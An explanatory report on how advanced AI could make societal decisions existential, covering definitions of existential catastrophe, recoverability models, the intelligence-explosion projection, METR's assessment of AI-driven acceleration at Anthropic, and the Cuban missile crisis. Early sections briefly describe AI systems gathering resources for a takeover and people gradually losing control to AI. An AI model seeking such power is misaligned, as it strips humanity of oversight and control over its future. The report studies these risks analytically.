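# Why advanced AI could give society's decisions existential stakes

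## The argument and its terms

A societal decision is a choice by a government, company, other institution or the public whose effects reach far beyond the people who make it. Examples include going to war, closing schools in an epidemic and releasing a powerful new technology. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would make such decisions far more dangerous to get wrong, because mistakes that earlier societies survived and corrected could become permanent. They mostly use "advanced AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks, or at least at those with the most economic value.

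Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by 80,000 Hours in September 2025, gives a short version of the argument. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to tackle large global problems, and the article aims to interest readers in building AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation. Qureshi begins with past failures by institutions, which ignored climate scientists for decades, responded badly to the first warnings of COVID-19 and entered wars that all sides later regretted. Sometimes people had the facts wrong or failed to see what was coming, and sometimes they knew about the problem but still failed to act or to agree on a response.

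Advanced AI would add new problems to this record. Qureshi expects a large population of very capable AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps without a new instruction for each one. Their goals might differ from human ones. AI systems could develop new technologies, including weapons, faster than people can study the risks. States and groups could come into conflict over who controls AI and who benefits from it. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, people might have only months to make decisions that once took years. Qureshi concludes that the chance of missteps is high and that "the stakes could be existential".

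The 2025 article covers that last step in one sentence, and Qureshi (2026) describes it in more detail in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. Humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a small group could use AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else. Qureshi thinks rapid automation would make both outcomes more likely. AI systems that already hold crucial roles in the economy could more easily gather the resources for a takeover, and automated research could produce a weapon before anyone has built protection against its misuse.

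Qureshi does not number the premises. One way to reconstruct them is this:

1. Institutions often make serious mistakes, including mistakes they could have avoided. (Empirical: a claim about history.)
2. Advanced AI would bring several hard problems at about the same time: a population of capable agents, new weapons whose risks nobody yet understands, and conflict over who controls AI. (Empirical: a forecast.)
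3. People would have less time for each decision than they had for comparable decisions in the past. (Empirical: a forecast.)
4. Harder problems and less time make serious mistakes likely, unless people become better at deciding. (Empirical: a claim about cause and effect.)
5. Some of these mistakes could do harm that nobody could ever repair. (Empirical: a forecast, and the one with the least direct evidence.)
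6. A permanent loss on this scale is far worse than a terrible loss from which humanity recovers. (Evaluative.)

It follows that the quality of decisions during the transition to advanced AI could determine whether humanity keeps most of its future.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about irreparable harm. Regretted wars and slow responses to epidemics show that serious mistakes are common, but humanity survived all of them, so they are weak evidence that a future mistake would be fatal. Bostrom (2002) observed in *Existential Risks* that people's attitudes to risk developed through trial and error with disasters such as plague, and that even the worst of these did not determine humanity's long-term fate. People may therefore have wrongly learned to rely on trial and error, which is a poor method when humanity could not recover from the first error.

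The forecast of shorter decision times can be stated more exactly. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 study of how safeguards against AI could fail, Sienicki and Sienicki compare the typical time between important new AI capabilities coming into use with the time people need to assess such a change and respond adequately. If the first is shorter, new capabilities come into use faster than people can respond to them. They add that this alone does not prove danger, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may hold back a release until the controls are ready.

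Qureshi acknowledges that AGI may be decades away and that bottlenecks may slow its effects, which would leave more time to adapt. But she argues that even a 10% chance of a fast transformation would justify preparing for one. Specialists disagree about the danger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called fears of extinction "preposterous", arguing that engineers can make AI safe. Qureshi cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI could lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or more, and between a third and a half of the participants put it at 10% or higher. These figures are opinions, and Qureshi concedes that people may exaggerate or underestimate the dangers of their own field.

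### Existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but it is not an adequate definition, for reasons Greaves (2023) gives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so only premature extinction can count. If humans evolved into another species with the same capacity for thought and feeling, the end of our species need not be terrible. And some outcomes would be about as bad as extinction while leaving people alive. For example, the survivors of an all-out nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world.

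Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, therefore prefers a definition based on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by a large fraction of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would. She suggests 90% as the fraction and says 50% would also be reasonable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) quotes a looser definition from the philosopher Toby Ord: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines that potential.

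This report uses a working definition close to both: an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. "Most" puts the threshold near the lower of Greaves's two figures.

Not everyone agrees that extinction would be enormously bad. Some ethical theories give little weight to people who would otherwise never exist, and others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness. Greaves thinks that people with such views would still want the wider concept of existential catastrophe, since they would probably count a permanent worldwide tyranny as one.

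The other difficulty is that nobody may be able to recognise permanence at the time. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else keeps organising resistance and rationally hopes for a recovery that will never come. In real cases, too, people have to judge how probable permanence is before the evidence is complete.

### Decision quality

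Decision quality is how well a choice uses the information, options and time available when someone makes it, regardless of how it turns out. Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, divide it into slightly different components. Walls (2016), in *Whats a Good Decision*, lists information, alternatives, values and logic. McCombs School of Business' *Decision Quality* adds the correct framing of the problem and a commitment to act, and neither list includes success.

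The reason is that real decisions are made under uncertainty, so a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one can turn out well. A surgeon can recommend an operation that is clearly worth its risks and still lose the patient, and a drunk driver can get home safely. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge the quality of a decision separately from its outcome. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched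 cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

Twenty students are a small sample, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a replication database, lists the attempt as successful.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey point out that when an observer cannot find out what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision. Results also teach people about the odds when similar decisions recur. Neither use of outcomes helps much with the gravest societal decisions, because these are rare. But the records are often good enough to reconstruct what the people in charge knew.

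Hindsight bias can affect the claim that institutions often make avoidable mistakes, because the 2025 article compares actual decisions with what looks "obviously necessary" in hindsight. Establishing the claim requires cases in which someone could have chosen better with the information available at the time, not just a list of disasters. Good outcomes need the same scrutiny, since a crisis that ended well may have done so by luck.

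80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often choose war over a less damaging settlement because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. In a commitment problem, all the parties would gain from a deal but cannot trust one another to keep it. Each government may choose sensibly, given what it expects of the others, and still end up in a war that none of them wanted. Better judgement inside each government would not prevent such a war unless it also helped them find terms they could trust.

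### Recoverable error

A recoverable error is a mistake that people can notice and correct before its harm becomes permanent. Almost every decision uses something up for good. *Introduction to Decision Analysis* quotes Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who defines a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". A government that buys the wrong vaccine does not get its money back, but it can buy another vaccine. Existential stakes depend on whether people can still stop or repair the harm.

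*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same distinction for accidents in which people lose control of AI systems. It calls loss of control "strict" only if society could never recover, with human extinction as the clearest example. It calls all other cases "bounded", however much damage they do.

Severity and recoverability are therefore separate measures. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one leaves knowledge and the means of reconstruction intact and the other destroys them. A collapse may last for centuries and still be reversible, so anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable.

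Their paper turns this into a simple piece of probability. Take a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part. Then:

**chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × chance that recovery fails**

In this argument, recovery fails if humans die out, permanently lose the capacity to sustain a civilisation, or permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. Survival alone is not enough, because the survivors might have no way to regain control. If the catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and recovery had a 10% chance of failing afterwards, the existential risk by this route would be 1%. (These figures are only an example; Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates.) The equation holds whatever the causes are, because the second factor is the probability that recovery fails given that the catastrophe has happened.

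Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for existential outcomes that happen without such a catastrophe. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they had no practical way to take the decisions back. The total existential risk is the sum of the two terms, so the product equals the total only if the chance of a gradual loss is zero.

### From one decision to many

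The transition to advanced AI would involve many decisions. The following extension is an illustration that appears in none of the works above, and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that a society faces *n* independent decisions. Each has a chance *e* of ending in a serious error, and each serious error has a chance *r* of being impossible to recover from. A single decision then does permanent harm with probability *e* × *r* and avoids it with probability 1 − *e* × *r*. The society avoids permanent harm *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *e* × *r*)ⁿ, which gives:

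**risk = 1 − (1 − *e* × *r*)ⁿ**

| Decisions (*n*) | Chance of serious error (*e*) | Chance that an error is irrecoverable (*r*) | At least one serious error | At least one irrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 88% | about 2% |
| 20 | 20% | 5% | 99% | about 18% |
| 20 | 10% | 5% | 88% | about 9.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 2.5% | 99% | about 9.5% |

In the top row, the society will very probably make at least one serious mistake, yet its risk of permanent harm is about 2%. A society can make frequent errors and still be reasonably safe if it can recover from nearly all of them. With *e* at 20% and *r* at 5%, the risk is about 18%. Halving either the chance of error or the chance that an error is irrecoverable lowers the risk to about 9.5%. In this arithmetic, the same proportional reduction in either chance has the same effect, although one may be much easier to achieve than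 the other.

Haste could raise both *e* and *r*, because people with little time decide worse and have less time to notice their mistakes. If haste doubled both, the risk from each decision would quadruple. This is the simplest form of the argument from speed, but its result depends heavily on *r*, which nobody has measured for decisions about advanced AI.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Several governments might rely on the same AI model for advice, so one flaw could mislead them all. Such correlation could lower the risk or raise it. If the twenty decisions at 20% and 5% always went right or wrong together, and the whole group of errors still had only a 5% chance of being irrecoverable, the risk would fall from 18% to 1%, because society would in effect be taking only one gamble. But recovery usually depends on someone else having got things right, such as a country that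 kept its laboratories open or a company whose systems still work. If everyone failed at once and nobody could repair the damage, *r* would approach 100% and the risk would approach 20%.

Real decisions also come in sequence. A near miss can improve the next decision by frightening people into preparing, while a bad treaty or a lost year can worsen it by removing options. The formula counts only harm that begins with an error, so it omits the gradual handover of control through steps that each looked reasonable, as well as the well-judged gamble that goes wrong.

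Historical and recent cases can show which of these conditions hold in practice. Four questions apply to each case. What did people decide? How much time did they have between the first usable warning and the point when waiting amounted to a decision? Did they have a better option, given what they knew then? If they chose wrongly, could anyone have undone the error?

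## The projection of a century of technology in ten years

Whether people would have less time for each decision depends on how fast advanced AI would change technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after AI systems could do as much research as all human researchers together, which they expect within two decades, and perhaps within one. The intelligence explosion in their title is a period in which AI improves very fast because AI does the research that improves it.

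"A century" here means the progress the world would make in a hundred years if technology kept improving at roughly its rate since 1925. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened in a single decade starting in 1925, physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Thirty former colonies would have become independent states within a year, and governments would have founded the United Nations, the World Bank and NATO in less than eight months.

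The first step of the estimate is to project how fast the supply of research would grow, and the second is to project how much technology that research would yield.

### Why AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. How much that effort grows depends on how many AI models the world can run.

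The computing power available for running models, called inference compute, grows about 2.5-fold a year. The capacity of Nvidia's installed chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and the revenue of AI companies, together with falling chip prices, suggests about 2.7-fold. Models also become cheaper to run. In late 2022, the company OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (pieces of words) from its model GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model with a better test score cost about $0.04 for the same amount, which works out at a tenfold fall each year. If 2.5 times as much computing power runs models that are ten times as efficient, it can run 25 times as many copies:

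**2.5 × 10 = 25**

The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, and population growth will eventually limit it further. AI research effort that grows 25x a year increases by roughly 2,400%, so the paper describes it as growing 600 times faster. This figure compares growth rates and does not mean that AI already does much research. If AI systems did the work of 1,000 researchers today, they would do the work of 25,000 in a year, still few compared with the world's roughly ten million human researchers. Two years after that, they would do the work of more than 15 million.

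The figure of 25 is less certain than it looks. Prices reflect profit margins and better chips as well as better models, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also use a rule of thumb based on effective training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective training compute has been growing more than tenfold a year, and they assume that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But one of the scaling results in their notes implies that halving the running cost takes four times as much effective compute. In that case, a tenfold rise would make models only about three times cheaper to run, and AI effort would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

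Other omissions make the 25x figure too low. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, informally estimated that these add another threefold gain a year. The figure is also based on developers spending all the gains on running more copies, when they could run fewer, smarter ones.

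These trends cannot all last. The largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold more before they meet limits such as the supply of electricity. After that, much depends on what the paper calls a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that make the next systems better, without extra hardware. The loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. If each generation of AI researchers found smaller improvements than the last, the loop would slow down and eventually stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that it would keep accelerating.

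### How much technology the research would yield

A thousand times as much research would produce less than a thousand times as much progress, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort, which is called "fishing out". According to the economists MacAskill and Moorhouse follow, the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly the same.

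An idea production function combines both effects in one equation:

**growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)**

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Economists usually measure *A* by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. The exponent λ (lambda) describes stepping on toes. With the paper's value of 0.75, having 100 times as many researchers speeds up progress only about 30-fold. The exponent β (beta) describes fishing out. With a value of 2.4, each time the level of technology doubles, the same amount of research produces about a fifth as much progress.

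From this, the notes to the paper derive how much research a century of progress in ten years would need:

1. On the normal path, research effort grows 4% a year, and technology settles at a growth rate of λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, technology improves about 3.5-fold.
2. To do the same in ten years, technology must grow ten times as fast. Since progress rises with *S* to the power 0.75, research effort must first jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold.
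3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. To keep the new pace, research effort must then grow at ten times its usual rate, or 40% a year. Over ten years this multiplies it by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29.
4. The whole increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold.

The formula in the note mistakenly uses the growth rate of technology instead of the growth rate of research effort. As written, it would give about 70, but the note's calculation uses the correct numbers.

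This derivation assumes that research effort jumps at the start. If it rises smoothly instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse say it must roughly double every year, which amounts to about 1,000-fold growth in ten years. Solving their equation directly shows that yearly doubling yields only about 80 years of progress, and that a full century requires growth of about 2.2-fold a year, or 2,700-fold in all. This difference is small compared with the growth they forecast.

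### The conservative case

In their conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and no software feedback loop follows. In their aggressive scenario, AI reaches that point soon and the loop takes off. These are the increases over the following ten years:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | no growth | 1,000x |
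| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000x | 10,000,000x |
| Inference compute | 1,000x | 10,000x |
| AI research effort | about 10⁷ (5x a year) | about 10¹⁴ (25x a year) |

Even the conservative growth of 5x a year would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade, by their calculation. (Direct solution of the equation gives about 280.)

So far the model counts only cognitive work, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which research effort equals cognitive work to the power 0.7 times physical inputs to the power 0.3. They take the 0.7 from the share of research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs do not grow, the initial jump in cognitive work must be about 3.7 times larger, and its later growth about 43% faster, to produce the same research effort. Cognitive work would then have to grow about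 7,400-fold over the decade. In the main text they allow for 10,000-fold growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* then compares this requirement with its forecast, but the forecast in the text doesn't match the one in the table. The text gives a range from a ten-billion-fold to a hundred-trillion-fold increase. The upper figure matches the table's aggressive scenario. The lower figure is a thousand times larger than the ten-million-fold increase in the table's conservative scenario, although the text describes the same conditions. The factors in the conservative column multiply to ten million, so the mistake is probably in the text. The web version of the paper has the same mismatch.

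With the correct figure, the conservative forecast exceeds the requirement by a factor of a thousand instead of a million. Their conclusion still follows from their model, but the margin for anything the model leaves out is much smaller.

### Technology speeds up and people do not

A century of technology in ten years would differ from history running ten times faster, in which the same events would just happen sooner, because people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. Many institutions would also keep their usual timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American medicines regulator, which must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its final trial results.

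They suggest imagining the past century with all its new technology, but with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

Anything that helped people and institutions decide faster would help them keep up with the technology. AI advisers might help considerably, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to still limit the speed of decisions. The same decade could bring longer, healthier lives and great wealth, and they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They claim that it would bring problems for which governments should prepare in advance.

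Some technologies would speed up more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few physical experiments, so AI could advance them very quickly. Drug development and particle physics would move more slowly. A government might face decades of software progress within a few years while its researchers still waited for the results of ordinary medical trials.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

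Growth economists have a general reason to doubt such forecasts. When a job needs several inputs that cannot replace one another, the scarcest input limits the result. Suppose a research project takes two years, one year of thinking and one year of experiments. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take a year, so even unlimited AI labour would only double its speed.

The model with physical inputs has no such limit. With its exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, a large enough increase in thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher possibility, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers would first take on the tasks that many of them can do at once. Eventually extra researchers would have almost nothing useful to do, because progress would depend on experiments that have to run one after another.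 In that case, growth rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to growth.

In this version, the conservative ten-million-fold increase raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the old rate. A century in ten years needs a tenfold rise, so the forecast only just holds, and the calculation does not account for fishing out. The authors concede that with these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether extra thinking has diminishing returns or almost none.

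They reply that AI systems could plan each experiment far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to work in them. Finally, they argue that total progress is an average, so very fast progress in some fields could make up for a lack of progress in others.

The reply about averages is weaker than it looks because, as their notes mention, a part of the economy can shrink as a share of output when its productivity rises quickly. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900, but after huge gains in productivity it makes up less than 1% of national output. Very rapid progress in mathematics and software might likewise do little for the economy as a whole. But the average matters less for the argument about decisions, because a government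 can face a dangerous new capability in computing or biology while productivity statistics barely move.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and people rightly move slowly where errors could kill. Electricity is one of their precedents. Factories gained little from it for decades, until owners redesigned buildings and production around electric motors.

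MacAskill and Moorhouse answer part of this. They argue that a fixed delay of a few years between research and its use would only postpone the fast decade. They also expect a few countries to drop rules that slow down industry, gaining economic and military advantages that would put pressure on the rest to follow. Their first answer fails if delays grow as inventions pile up, which is likely when the same officials and managers have to deal with all of them.

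Slow adoption would give societies more time for decisions about jobs, schools and medical care, where change depends on millions of people and organisations. It would give much less protection when a single laboratory, army or company can use a new technology. AI companies, for example, can use a new model in their own research before they sell it.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

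They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they consider anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the central estimate is that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

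Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on the rest of their work. Progress in the preceding years may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

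Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that the deletions make the work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of the conclusions and says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

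Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated it at 1.5 times or more in September, in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) The figure in the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz adds that a doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. People who saw only the released models could still argue that the pace had not changed.

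### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly use models as assistants, and the models do not yet make most of the important contributions on their own.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Training compute is used to build the final model, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI helped them produce more ideas, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the rate of progress would then require either doubling both inputs or increasing labour alone about 3.5-fold.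 When he counts the extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

The two positions partly concern different questions. If AI makes researchers more productive and the company buys more computing power as a result, AI is still part of the reason for the purchase. But the distinction matters for the forecast because a speed-up that needs more chips can go only as fast as companies can get them, and governments could slow it by restricting research compute, as Tadepalli points out. The software feedback loop in the 2025 paper needs no extra hardware.

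Researchers' output is harder to measure than the models' test scores. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this means each researcher achieves at least twice as much, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A reader's comment on Kwa's post suggests that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but may still find good ones about as often as before.

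Employees claimed far larger gains in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review, it had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly.

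Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a large gain for researchers could produce only a twofold gain in the models. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, Anthropic would have to find improvements in algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and the computing power for tests matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Since the faster pace has also used up easy ideas, Cotra guesses that the gain for researchers must by now be about tenfold.

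Her guess is close to the employees' figure of 12, but this is not strong confirmation, because one number comes from a simple model and the other from a quick poll. The available figures measure quite different things:

| Quantity | Estimate | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of AI models that the world could run (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25x more each year | How much useful research the copies would do |
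| Code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day (Kwa) | 8x the 2021–2024 level | The value of the code, and all other research work |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity (METR) | 12x | Delays elsewhere in the company |
| Labour gain needed to double the models' progress (Cotra) | about 10x | Any direct measurement of labour |
| Progress of Anthropic's models on tests (METR) | 1.9x the earlier rate | Work without easily checked answers |
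| Technology in general, for a century in ten years (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 10x the usual rate | How long people take to adopt it |

Cotra's estimate allows a rough check on the model of a century in ten years. If ten times as much labour only doubles the pace of progress, the exponent on research effort is about 0.3, well below the paper's 0.75. If this held for all research, effort would have to jump about 2,100-fold at the start, instead of 21.5-fold, and increase about 60,000-fold over the whole decade. That is still far below the conservative forecast of a ten-million-fold increase. The calculation applies a guess about one company to the entire economy, so it is only an illustration. It suggests that ordinary diminishing returns would have to be very severe to invalidate the projection, while logarithmic returns could easily do so.

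Anthropic's evidence does not show which kind applies to technology in general. It covers about one year and concerns software, where researchers can test ideas without a laboratory or a clinical trial. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this conclusion. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). That is possible, but it extends a short and uncertain trend a long way. Anthropic's evidence does make it harder to dismiss the idea that AI can speed up its own development, which was mostly a forecast in March 2025.

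### How long it took to notice

The assessment also gives a small example of a decision made while technology was moving quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the abilities of its models to the safeguards the company promises. One threshold in the policy applies when progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company therefore has to judge how fast its own research is moving.

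METR later found that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it had already done so.

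A better public assessment in August would probably have required giving independent reviewers earlier access, since the relevant evidence was inside the company. The mistake, if it was one, was recoverable because the risk was low and the reviewers could correct the record. But the review was published 16 weeks after the date of the July models. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have made as much progress in that time as they previously made in about 32 weeks.

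## The Cuban missile crisis and the value of time to decide

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. The crisis that followed lasted thirteen days and probably brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than any other. It is a good test of whether shorter deadlines lead to worse decisions, because President John F. Kennedy changed his mind when he had time to think. He also secretly recorded many of the meetings, so historians can compare what his advisers believed with what was actually happening.

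### From an air strike to a bargain

Kennedy learned of the missiles on the morning of 16 October and called together about a dozen advisers, who became known as the ExComm (Executive Committee). They had almost no plans ready. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September against putting such missiles in Cuba, but nobody had considered what to do if the warning failed. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later called this "a failure of foresight" and wrote that Kennedy had to begin "almost from a standing start" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also had no plan in case the Americans found the missiles early.

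On the first day, most of the group, including Kennedy, leaned towards bombing the missile sites. The main argument for haste was that the missiles would soon be ready to fire. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said any air strike had to come before then, because a missile that survived might hit an American city.

Over the next few days the advisers found reasons to doubt this plan. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a strike without warning to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Bombing would kill Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev might respond by seizing West Berlin. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, so a strike would probably lead to an invasion. A naval blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it would stop more weapons from arriving and give Khrushchev time to reconsider. If it failed, the president could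 still order an air strike. He chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later.

Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and on the morning of 27 October he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. That day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that the United States would bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait.

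Most of the ExComm opposed trading the American missiles in Turkey, an ally, for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Kennedy thought much of the world would consider the trade fair. That evening his brother told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba, and that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months if Moscow kept this part secret. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, although he had only a private assurance about Turkey, which he could not enforce. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* describes several more weeks of argument over Soviet bombers in Cuba and the inspection of the missiles' removal.

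By the last weekend, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that most or all of the medium-range missiles were ready to fire, so the deadline that had made an air strike look urgent had passed, yet a bargain was still possible. Kennedy had more time than his advisers first thought. He had also gained time by keeping the discovery secret for six days, when neither Congress nor the public could demand an immediate response.

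### What the advisers did not know

The ExComm did not know that the Soviet Union had about 100 tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba. These were smaller battlefield weapons, carried by short-range rockets, cruise missiles and bombers, and Soviet forces could have used them against an American invasion. Late in the crisis the Americans photographed a launcher for rockets that could carry such warheads, but had no evidence that the warheads were there. They also thought Cuba held roughly 10,000 Soviet troops, but there were about 40,000. McNamara learned of the tactical warheads only in 1992, when a Soviet general described them at a conference in Havana.

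Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission. No one knows whether his officers would have obeyed during an invasion. One reason to doubt it is that the officers who shot down the spy plane had acted without Moscow's approval.

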